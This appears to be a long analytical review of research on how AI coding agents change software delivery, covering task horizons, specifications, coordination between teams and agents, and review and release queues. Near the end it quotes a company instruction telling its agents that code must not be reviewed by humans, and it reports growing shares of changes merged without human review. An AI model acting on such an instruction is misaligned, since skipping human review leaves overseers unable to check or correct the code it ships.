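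The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. As Faisal notes, METR estimated rather than measured most of the human times in the new set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of one 40-hour working week could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

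The horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

AI models have improved fastest on tasks with checkable answers, partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can score each attempt. Newsroom America reports that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which analyses Epoch AI's own measures of AI progress, similarly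 warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

METR's update included some of these harder-to-score tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR also asked models to design evaluations, and reports differ slightly on the results. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, while Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also report that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal's milder version fits that rating better, because a design can be nearly good enough and still not be one that a research team would adopt.

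In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. A software team makes the same kind of mistake when it builds an accurate report about something the sales managers don't need to know.

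This evidence bears only indirectly on product design, because designing an evaluation for AI researchers is specialised work and probably harder than deciding how customers download invoices. METR also had only a few judgment tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal, says such tasks are much harder to study and "especially to quantify". Models went from clearly below the bar to just above it in a year, so the weakness may not last. But nobody has a doubling time for judgment that could be used to predict when models will be good at it. When METR (2026) evaluated the newer Mythos 5.2, it called the model a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 specifically "on verifiable tasks".

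### Faster mock-ups

Faster coding helps most directly with design when a team builds a prototype, such as a rough, sometimes clickable mock-up of a screen, to find out what people want. Brooks listed rapid prototyping among the promising ways to attack essential difficulty, because clients usually can't say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it.

One engineer in the LessWrong discussion used to spend about 10% of their working time building interface mock-ups for stakeholders. Language models made this roughly five times faster, but the engineer still spent about as much time on it because the mock-ups became more detailed and interactive and went through more rounds. The engineer thought this led to considerably better products.

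That is a speedup of about 5 per mock-up, but it saved the engineer no hours. Making only the same mock-ups as before would have taken 2% of the old working time instead of 10%, leaving 8% for something else. The engineer in effect used that 8% to make better designs.

Extra rounds can still shorten a project if they catch a mistake that would take much longer to fix later. A sales manager trying a clickable sales report with made-up figures might ask why the building firm appears under the South. At that stage, changing the rule takes an afternoon. If the question first comes up after release, the company may have to change 12 services again and correct the stored records. If the extra rounds only improve the layout, customers may get a nicer product on the same date. The engineer's account doesn't separate these cases, and nobody measured whether the products were better.

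Each round also needs somebody to review the mock-up. An engineer who can make one in an hour instead of five may have it ready on Monday morning, but the sales manager still needs half an hour to try it and might not be free until Thursday. Five rounds like that take longer than two, however quickly the engineer works. Showing three versions at one meeting would make better use of the speed.

### Writing the specification first

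In specification-driven development, a team writes a detailed specification of what the software should do, and agents write the code from it. The team starts with requirements and expected behaviour, adds the technical design, and breaks the result into tasks. Agents then carry out the tasks and run tests based on the specification. If the software does the wrong thing because the specification was wrong or incomplete, the team corrects the specification and has the agents redo the affected code.

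A specification for the customer region might require the agents to use the default delivery address, record "Unknown" if there isn't one, and never guess from the billing address. It would name the accounts service as the owner of the value and list 20 sample customers with the right region for each. With this specification, most of the remaining work is mechanical.

But somebody had to make each of those decisions. A programmer writing the payment code by hand may notice halfway through that customers who collect their goods from the shop have no delivery address, and ask an accountant what to do. When an agent writes the code, this design work moves to before or after the coding. People have to think of those customers in advance, or the agent has to stop and ask. Otherwise it will guess, as Spotify's agent did in the data migration, and somebody has to catch the guess in review.

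One developer quoted in the LessWrong discussion described working this way in early 2025. The developer and Claude would "agonize over the tests and docs", and then a group of agents worked on the code until it met them. The developer reported averaging about 10,000 lines a day on each of three projects. Roughly 90% of the lines were acceptable, and the developer had to fix or rewrite the rest by hand. The developer also warned that anyone who wasn't already very experienced would ruin a codebase this way. Because Claude helped with the specification, some of the design work may have become faster as well as moving into that stage, but the developer gave no figure for this.

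There is an old argument that nothing has really changed, because a sufficiently detailed specification is a program and writing it is programming. Bennett recalls a remark by the software researcher David Parnas, quoted by Brooks, that automatic programming had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought everyday language was a poor choice for writing programs, because people can easily write nonsense in it that doesn't look like nonsense. The instruction "Count each sale in the customer's region" seems clear, but it doesn't specify which region to use for earlier sales when a customer moves.

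A specification for a model can be much shorter than the program, because a model can often interpret a loosely worded instruction sensibly, while a compiler needs every detail. Asana's five-sentence prompt was enough because thousands of existing tests already showed what the result should do, which is not the case for a new feature.

Even a full record can leave gaps. Bennett describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for making websites. The original had good documentation and a large set of tests, so most of the specification already existed. AI agents reviewed the code and responded to one another's comments. But the released version couldn't at first run even the basic default application, and outside researchers found security problems.

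According to one of their reports, the team had decided which features existed and then copied the tests for those features. These tests covered normal use well but didn't check what happens when middleware, the code that can check a visitor's permissions before a page loads, lacks a part it needs. The team considered middleware covered because its other tests had passed. The agents had plenty of specification to work from, but choosing which parts to bring over was a design decision that nobody had examined closely enough.

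A written specification makes some decisions quicker to change. Four teams might argue for 10 days about a region partly because a mistake could mean another 24 days of implementation. If agents can redo the code in two days, the teams can agree on a provisional rule, try it and correct it. This works less well for decisions that have effects outside the code. Once the company has charged customers tax by region, or another firm's software has begun to rely on the field, editing the specification and running the agents again won't undo the mistake.

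## Dependencies within and between teams

A technical dependency exists when one program relies on another, as when a payment service can't charge tax by region until the accounts service supplies the region. The dependency adds work, because somebody has to write both sides to fit together and then test them, but it causes waiting only if different people write them. One developer with an agent that can edit both services can choose the region field's name and format in the morning and use them in the afternoon.

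Within a team, a developer may need a colleague to finish something, explain something or agree to something. Suppose the checkout code rounds the tax twice, and the developer adding the region can't see why. The colleague who wrote it can explain in 20 minutes. That takes 40 minutes of the team's effort, plus any wait until the colleague is free. Agreement takes more effort, because a one-hour meeting of five people uses five hours.

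Dependencies between teams usually add far more waiting than work. The payment team might need half an hour to check and approve the region field, but it has deadlines for other work. If it gets to the request after six working days, a half-hour check has delayed the project by six days. The accounts team could write its part of the change ten times faster without shortening this delay. AI might help if it also freed some of the payment team's time, although the team could easily fill that time with its own projects.

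### How the number of links grows

Before he wrote *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks made a simpler argument about people in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He pointed out that a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and that each pair may need to communicate. Four people make 6 pairs, eight make 28 and 20 make 190. Newcomers also need training from people who already know the project. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law.

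The formula gives the largest possible number of links, and companies organise themselves to need fewer. Suppose each of the four teams in the customer region project has five members. If all 20 people had to agree with one another, there would be 190 links. If each team makes its own internal decisions and sends one person to talk to the other teams' representatives, there are only 46 links, with 10 inside each team and 6 between teams.

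This works as long as most changes stay inside one team. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway observed that organisations produce systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication, an observation now called Conway's law. Two parts of a system fit together only if the people who build them agree on how, so the boundaries in the code tend to fall where the boundaries between teams are. Herbsleb and Grinter of Bell Laboratories reasoned that splitting an organisation across countries should then make its software hard to assemble. In the project they studied, integration was the hardest part, largely because informal conversation between the sites had broken down.

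The customer region cuts across these boundaries, so one small field requires all four teams to agree.

### Working out who needs to talk to whom

Brooks's formula treats all pairs alike. Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013), used a method that picks out the pairs who actually need to coordinate. It starts from two tables of numbers, or matrices. In the notation of *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, matrix A has a 1 wherever a person works on a task, and matrix D has a 1 wherever one task depends on another. The coordination requirements are

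CR = A × D × Aᵀ

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. For any two people, the entry in CR adds up the dependencies between one person's tasks and the other's. If the entry is zero, they have nothing to coordinate.

Suppose Ana looks after the accounts service, Ben the payment service and Cleo the reporting service. Payment and reporting both need the customer's region from accounts. They also depend on each other, even if neither calls the other, because the tax calculation and the sales reports must handle a customer's move in the same way. Dependencies like this one matter in practice. Cataldo and Herbsleb built D by counting how often two files had changed together, which predicted coordination needs better than references between pieces of code did.

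With the services in the order accounts, payment, reporting, and the people in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, the calculation is:

```
    A             D             Aᵀ            CR
  1 0 0         0 1 1         1 0 0         0 1 1
  0 1 0    ×    1 0 1    ×    0 1 0    =    1 0 1
  0 0 1         1 1 0         0 0 1         1 1 0
```

Each person has exactly one service, so the dependencies between the services become dependencies between the people, and all three pairs have to coordinate. Now suppose Ana uses coding agents to edit all three services:

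```
    A             D             Aᵀ            CR
  1 1 1         0 1 1         1 0 0         6 0 0
  0 0 0    ×    1 0 1    ×    1 0 0    =    0 0 0
  0 0 0         1 1 0         1 0 0         0 0 0
```

The figure of 6 comes from counting each of the three dependencies in both directions. Ana handles all of them and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone else to keep the edits consistent.

However, Ben still owns the payment service and Cleo the reporting service, so each has to approve Ana's edit to their service. If approvals count as tasks too, both approvals depend on Ana's edits, which links Ana to Ben and Cleo again. Only the link between Ben and Cleo is gone, leaving two links instead of three.

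The saving grows with the number of owners. If n people or teams each own one service, and all the services depend on one another, a single editor reduces the links from n(n − 1)/2 to n − 1. Four teams need three links instead of six, and 12 separate owners need 11 instead of 66. This assumes that the owners agree. If Ben wants to use the delivery address and Cleo wants to use the billing address, they still have to talk to each other.

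CR also counts links without measuring how many days each one takes. When Ana and Ben were both writing code for the region, they had a shared reason to answer each other's questions quickly. Once Ben only has to approve the project, Ana's request competes with all of Ben's other work. Two links of this kind could easily take longer than the original three.

### How much delay dependencies cause

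Some of the best measurements of such delays are more than 20 years old. In *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (2003), Herbsleb and Mockus examined records of software changes in two departments of Lucent, a telecommunications company with developers in several countries. In one department, changes took an average of about 5 days when everyone involved worked at the same site and 12.7 days when they worked at different sites. In the other, the averages were about 7 and 18 days, so changes involving multiple sites took roughly two and a half times as long in both departments.

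Distance didn't seem to directly cause the delay in changes split across sites. When Herbsleb and Mockus accounted for each change's size, the number of people who worked on it and the number of modules it touched, they found no significant difference in how long single-site and multi-site changes took. Multi-site changes involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. The pattern remained when they left out changes made by one person.

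This seems encouraging for Ana, since agents cut the number of people editing the code from three to one. But Herbsleb and Mockus counted only people who had requested a change or submitted code for it, so Ben and Cleo would no longer appear in their data, even if the project spent two weeks waiting for them. A change may also involve many people because it is difficult in a way that its size doesn't show, in which case it would be slow with one editor too.

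Herbsleb and Mockus also asked employees how often they had to wait for information, a discussion or a decision. The 92 who answered reported about as many delays involving other sites (an average of 1.9 a month) as at their own site (2.1), but the delays across sites lasted longer, an average of 2.4 days compared with 0.9. Employees had more trouble working out whom to contact at other sites and reaching them, but they didn't report more disagreement about priorities. This suggests that some of the time people spend waiting for another team is spent finding the right person, although sites aren't the same as teams.

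Cataldo and Herbsleb studied whether people who needed to coordinate were in a position to do so. Their measure, congruence, is the share of links in CR that match an actual opportunity to coordinate or an actual conversation. In the original three-person project, if Ana talks to both Ben and Cleo, but Ben and Cleo never talk to each other, congruence is two thirds. They measured it at a data-storage company with 114 developers and an automotive company with 380. Two people could count as connected if they were in the same team or worked at the same place. For the storage company, the researchers could also check whether the two had used the chat system or the change tracker to discuss a particular change.

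Higher congruence was associated with shorter completion times in both companies. Each type of congruence had a small effect, but together they were the second most important factor in reducing completion times at the storage company and the third at the automotive company, behind developers' experience. Completion time includes only the periods when a developer was assigned to the work, so it excludes much of the time a request waits in another team's queue. The effect on elapsed time could therefore be larger.

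In their data, both projects also fell far below Brooks's maximum. In an average month, each engineer at the storage company needed to coordinate with about 27 others, out of a possible 113. At the automotive company the figure was about 26 out of 379. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but the number of people each engineer must coordinate with doesn't seem to rise in proportion to project size. If a company used AI to run the same project with half the developers, each might therefore still need to coordinate with nearly as many people.

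### When developers talk to agents instead of colleagues

Loy argues in *Coding too fast to collaborate* (2026) that AI disrupts coordination by letting individuals work too fast for their team. Developers used to discuss technical design in meetings, in chat threads and at whiteboards. Now they increasingly discuss it with their agents, which is quicker but means that colleagues can't hear the reasoning or object to it. Product managers can't research and agree on new requirements as fast as developers can implement them, so some teams run out of specified work and start building with very little specification. Developers also wait longer for code review.

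Loy gives no data, but the first part of the argument fits Cataldo and Herbsleb's findings. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each edit their own service and discuss the design only with an agent, their services still depend on each other, but the three no longer discuss the design together. Congruence falls, and in their study lower congruence went with slower work and more software failures. If Ana edits all three services alone, she needs fewer conversations with colleagues. So whether talking to an agent is harmful depends partly on whether the company has also changed who does what.

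Some evidence suggests that AI moves people away from shared work. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied maintainers of open-source projects, who write code but also manage other people's contributions. Maintainers with access to GitHub Copilot did more coding and less project management, and they worked more on their own. The researchers could compare similar people on either side of an eligibility threshold for access, which makes it more likely that Copilot caused the change. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, Manuel Hoffmann says the results were strongest in the first year.

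That study concerns an autocomplete tool, and an agent that returns a whole pull request could have a different effect. It also measured what individual maintainers did, not how much coordination their projects needed. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) cites project-level research by Song and colleagues, who found that code contributions to open-source projects rose by 5.9% and coordination time by 8%. Both studies' results can be true if a maintainer with Copilot produces more code and other people have to discuss it.

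Developers report less dramatic changes in surveys. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), about nine in ten reported no change in the number of meetings or the time they spent in them, whether or not they used AI often. Participants in *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) did report spending less time communicating, because AI could explain code and find out who had written it. This would help with the difficulty of finding the right person at Lucent. Developers may no longer need to ask colleagues small questions but still meet as often, because people mostly hold meetings to reach agreement, while a question about old code often just needs an answer.

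Developers disagree about whether asking colleagues fewer questions is a good thing. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) reports two surveys of developers in Italian companies, with 27 and 17 respondents. One developer said that discussions with colleagues went better after exploring an unfamiliar topic with ChatGPT or Copilot. Another worried about people who "prefer asking AI rather than a more experienced colleague". The surveys are too small to show which experience is more common. *At What Cost?* (2026) points out that junior developers learn by asking colleagues questions, and cites a literature review that found little research on how AI affects communication between people in a team. There is even less evidence on agents than on autocomplete and chatbots.

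### Agents that have to work together

A developer who replaces several colleagues with agents may want to run those agents at the same time. In 2026, several research groups tested how well agents coordinate, mostly by comparing two or more agents with a single agent that did all the work.

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected the same code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could send messages to the other. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that received both features. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

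The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly improve success, because agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand. The most common cause, at 42%, was that one agent failed to account for work the other had clearly said it would do.

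The CooperBench team repeated the test in May with GPT-5.5, and the gap had almost closed. Two equal agents solved 51% of the tasks, against 56% for one agent (CooperBench, 2026). A pair with a leader, a shared task list and shared notes solved 61%. Better models and better organisation had removed most or all of the loss in quality, but the agents saved little time. The median task took one agent 3 minutes 50 seconds and two equal agents 3 minutes 26 seconds, although each had only half the work. The pair with a leader took 4 minutes 23 seconds, because the leader needed about two more minutes to combine the work after the other agent had finished.

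In CooperBench, the agents know they are working together. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that don't know this, as when developers in different teams separately give their agents work on the same code. Some pairs of requests were compatible but needed a common interface. Others called for incompatible edits to the same lines, although a different solution could satisfy both requests.

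| Test | Model | One agent with both tasks | Two agents at once | Two agents, organised differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues, January | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50% | 25% | Not tested |
| CooperBench, May | GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 61% with a leader and shared notes |
| Mediratta and colleagues, common interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% | 77% one after the other |
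| Mediratta and colleagues, conflicting edits | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% | 54% one after the other |

Telling Opus 4.8 that another agent was at work didn't help significantly, and in most versions of the test neither did letting the two exchange messages. The agents discussed the right subjects and often reached agreement. But they mainly checked for messages at the start and end of their work, so they left about a third of them unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Letting one agent finish before the other began worked much better and used about the same computation.

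Taking turns means that one agent waits for the other, as people often do when they handle a dependency, but an agent's turn may last minutes while another team's may last a week. Agents working on unrelated parts of the code don't need to wait for each other, so Mediratta and colleagues' objection that turn-taking would be impossible in a company with hundreds of developers would hold only if everyone were editing the same code. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats coordination as a scheduling problem, in which a planner gives agents parts that don't overlap and merges the results in order of their dependencies. *Claim Plane* (2026) cites another system, Co-Coder, that improved accuracy and saved time by dividing work this way when few dependencies crossed between agents.

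These benchmarks select tasks that cause trouble, so they don't show how often agents would interfere with each other's work at an ordinary company. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) give an example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. One agent makes a shop's software faster by keeping a copy of each price, and changes the existing update function so that it deletes the copy when it changes a price. Another agent, working at the same time, adds a function that changes many prices at once in the database without deleting the copies. Both changes work separately and merge without a conflict, but the shop keeps charging 100 for something that now costs 80.

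When Xia and colleagues constructed tasks in which two changes clashed, the combined code failed in 97% of runs. When they used 417 pairs of real changes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, only one of 834 runs failed this way. Such clashes may be rare, or Django's developers may have resolved them before merging the changes, in which case the coordination had already taken place. Giving the agent an accurate description of the other change fixed 82% of the constructed cases, but in practice somebody would have to know that the description was needed and write it in time.

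Teams of agents may be more useful on longer tasks. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams of eight on ten software projects. An ordinary team fully met 16% of the groups of requirements, against 8% for the single agent, but used 13 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The Relic system, in which the agents also propose and adopt rules for working together, reached 20% with about twice the single agent's tokens. The advantage nearly disappeared on shorter tasks, where Relic solved 28 of 47 pairs from CooperBench and a single agent with the same model solved 26.

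For the customer region project, these results favour giving one agent all the related edits, or having agents take turns where their work overlaps. *WideSWE* adds weak support, as it found a small advantage in working on all the repositories together. Ben's approval is still needed under either arrangement.

### Conventions nobody wrote down

Teams that have worked together for years also depend on each other in undocumented ways. Suppose the payment team never releases anything in the last three days of a month, because the accountants are closing the books. Any developer who has been at the company for a year knows this. An agent that finds no mention of it in the code, tickets or messages may schedule a payment release for the 30th.

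*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that AI assistants struggle to take into account company-specific coding standards and architectural conventions. Spotify's agent had this problem when it had to guess how old fields matched new ones. Even trivial conventions can matter. In tests by Mediratta and colleagues, some pairs of agents agreed on a correct design but still failed because they used different variable names or quotation marks, or put the same lines in a different order.

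*OpenSpec + Harness, Then We Added Engineers*, by an engineer who writes as austinxyz, describes what happened when colleagues wanted to adopt a workflow built around agents. Working alone, the engineer had cut the time to build a feature from two or three days to a few hours. With several people, more features were in progress at once, and two of them could rest on incompatible assumptions about the same interface. The engineer thinks these clashes waste more effort than conflicting edits, because people may discover them only after two weeks of parallel work.

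The engineer's solution was to make assumptions visible before coding starts. The agent reads the proposals for all other features in progress and lists the ones the new feature depends on. If the new feature needs an interface that a colleague is still changing, the colleague's specification has to be approved first. The team also keeps a file of known pitfalls for each part of the system, which agents read before working on it. At first everyone updated the same few shared files, but with four to six people this caused conflicts of its own. The account explains the workflow in detail but doesn't report how much time the team saved.

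Du and colleagues measured how much written rules help agents that are new to a team. The new agents' software behaved correctly in 25% of cases with no rules from earlier work, 35% when the agents could read rules that a previous team had developed, and 41% when the system also enforced those rules. A company could likewise enforce the payment team's habit by having its release system reject changes in the last three days of the month.

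People still have to notice a convention before they can write it down, and they have to keep the list of conventions current. Cataldo and Herbsleb studied two companies and found that in an average month, about 11% of an engineer's coordination needs at one company and about 21% at the other involved people the engineer hadn't needed to coordinate with the month before.

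## Reviewing, testing and releasing the code

Ana's agents can edit the payment service in an hour, but Ben has to approve the edit before it's merged, and the payment team has to release it before customers get it. In the hypothetical company's project, review takes 9 days, and waiting for other teams and releasing the code take another 12, so 21 of the 60 days come after the code is written.

### What a reviewer checks

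Ben can run automated tests to find out whether the payment service still does what the tests check. He has to judge the rest himself, such as whether the change solves the right problem and what happens to a customer with two delivery addresses. By reading the change, he also learns what his service now does, which he'll need to know when it breaks.

Writing code faster does not speed up its review, testing or release. Suppose Ana used to write a change in two days and Ben read it in an hour. An agent may cut Ana's two days to an hour, but Ben still has just as much code to understand.

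Each review may also take longer. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads. They then surveyed 2,590 of the company's developers in July and August 2026. Of the few hundred who compared reviewing with the time before AI, 60% said they more often received changes that were too large, and 13% said less often. A large change can take longer to review than its length suggests, because the reviewer has to work out how the edits affect one another, and the number of possible pairs of edits grows faster than the number of edits, as Brooks observed of pairs of people on a team.

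Developers who haven't read their agent's code can't explain it. Among respondents, 49% said they ran into this problem more often than before, and 26% said less often. One developer told the researchers that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's code, because the author's track record is no longer a guide. However, descriptions of changes seem to have improved. Only 20% said the descriptions lacked needed context more often than before, while 47% said less often.

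Practitioners believe that reviewers relax and read less closely when code looks clean and professional, even where it is wrong. This is one of 67 links between 26 factors in a causal theory from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, sampled 3,100 of the relevant ones, and used a language model to label the claims in them. They then built the theory from these labels, largely by hand. The theory records these beliefs about cause and effect, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

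*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of slower review. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses from January 2024 to April 2026. From mid-2025, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that line counts don't show. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on the AI-written pull requests but didn't ask for more rounds of changes.

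### How a queue forms

Reviewers divide their time among everyone's changes, so Ana's change also has to wait its turn. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for a pool of reviewers:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of pull requests the pool can review in a day, and arrivals is the average number submitted in a day. The result, in days, covers both the wait and the review itself. For a pool that can review 10 a day:

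| Arrivals a day | Capacity in use | Average time | Average number waiting or in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.25 days | 1.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | More than all of it | Grows without limit | Grows by about 2 a day |

Some changes have to wait even with 6 arrivals, because changes come in unevenly and reviewers can't use Monday's idle afternoon to review what arrives on Tuesday. Near full capacity, reviewers have hardly any idle time to catch up. Going from 8 arrivals to 9.5, an increase of only 19%, makes the average time four times as long.

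The formula assumes that pull requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that the reviewer pool works like one person who takes them one at a time in order of arrival, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that nothing leaves the queue without a review. Real teams break all of these assumptions. Several people review at once, urgent changes jump ahead, and when the queue gets long, reviewers hurry or the team merges without a review. The numbers won't match any real team, but waiting times tend to climb steeply as reviewers run out of spare time.

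Slower reviews increase delays, just as more arrivals do. If each review took 20% longer, the pool could complete 8.3 a day instead of 10, and with 8 arrivals a day the average time would rise from half a day to three days.

An agent that writes the whole customer region in one day submits 12 changes at once, which also breaks the assumption of random arrivals. A review pool that receives 8 other changes a day has capacity for only two more, so it would need about six days to review the extra 12.

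### When changes outrun reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If reviewers had started with 6 pull requests coming in for every 10 they could review, the same growth would have left them with about 19 coming in for every 15 they could review, and the backlog would have kept growing.

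The company avoided this mostly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. By these figures, about seven in eight of the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person at all.

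This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither measure would include faults that nobody had noticed yet. Reviews with comments never returned to their earlier speed, and the time from first commit to merge grew.

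In open-source projects, by contrast, human review of agents' code may have become more common. In public GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged pull requests from agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual share of unreviewed pull requests among those written by people. But the only reviewer was often the developer who had started the agent, so the conclusion depends on whether that counts as independent review.

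Shallow review could also make later reviews worse. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, people who skim changes don't learn how the code works, so they are less able to judge the next change. Newman and colleagues' survey supports part of this. In it, 62% of respondents agreed that review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase.

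### Delivery speed and stability

The most widely cited figures on review delays come from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work. In 2025 it analysed records from over 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* adds that delivery measures for whole organisations stayed flat. These are correlations reported by a vendor, and the teams that used AI heavily may have differed in other ways.

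Assuming review capacity stayed constant, the queue formula matches these two figures only if reviewers were initially using about a third of it. They may well have had that much slack, but it seems at least as likely that they also spent more hours reviewing or read less carefully.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses a new sample of 22,000 developers, so it doesn't continue the 2025 series. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, merged pull requests per developer were 16% higher, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests merged without any review. Faros could also follow changes through to release for about a tenth of the data. In that subset, releases per week fell by about 11% and the time from commit to release rose almost sixfold, with large differences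 between teams.

The 2026 figures are hard to reconcile. Faros also found that monthly incidents, meaning failures in running software, rose 58%, and that incidents per pull request rose 243%. If merged pull requests rose 16%, incidents per pull request should have risen only about 36%. The numbers may come from different sets of companies, but it would be unsafe to rely heavily on any one of them. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes at these companies over the two years.

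Faros also found that developers completed 66% more epics, which are large features that take weeks or months. This points towards faster delivery, but a team that works on more features at once can finish more of them even while each one takes longer, in which case a customer waiting for a particular feature would still get it later.

Google's DORA research programme measures delivery mainly by surveying developers about how often their teams release, how long a change takes to reach users, how often releases fail and how quickly teams recover. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), DORA's 2024 report associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.2% decrease in stability. TechTarget reports that in the 2025 survey, AI use was no longer associated with slower delivery but was still associated with less stable releases. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) also describes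 higher throughput, often with reduced stability.

Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) concludes that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros disagrees because, in its 2026 data, teams with strong engineering practices deteriorated as much as the others. Another DORA survey might have helped settle this, but Google has decided to no longer run it every year, according to Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026). In May 2026, DORA published a report on the financial return from AI, which DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises as predicting that productivity will dip for one to three months before output rises.

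### Testing more changes

Changes can also queue for automated testing, since each one needs time on a machine. Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. In Coelho's interview, the technology writer Jennifer Riggins explains that Git, the standard program for storing versions of code, couldn't keep up and disrupted the company's automated testing. Anthropic replaced Git with its own system, which also increased its testing capacity by about 25%.

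Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back to an earlier version after a fault. Waits for testing are probably easier to shorten than waits for review, because companies can usually add machines faster than they can train reviewers.

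### Whether AI can do the reviewing

Companies can use AI to review code as well as write it, and some have already removed people from review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Develocity's *A Model of the AI-Native SDLC*, a paper by the head of a software vendor, accepts that review and release hold most companies back today. It argues that both can keep pace with coding if companies rebuild them around agents, and that deciding what to build then becomes the bottleneck.

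How much an AI reviewer helps depends on whether its approval replaces a person's. For example, a pool of reviewers might be able to handle 10 reviews a day but receive 12. If the AI only adds comments and people work no faster, all 12 still need a person and the queue keeps growing. If its comments let people review 30% faster, capacity rises to 13 and the average time for a review, including waiting, is one day. If the AI can approve 40% of changes alone, only about 7 a day reach people, and the average time for those falls to roughly a third of a day.

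In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers had used AI for reviewing. Among those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume of reviews, and if anything slightly harder. The most likely reason is that people with long queues turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI reviewing fails to help. But 54% also said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, so a careful reviewer still has to read the code.

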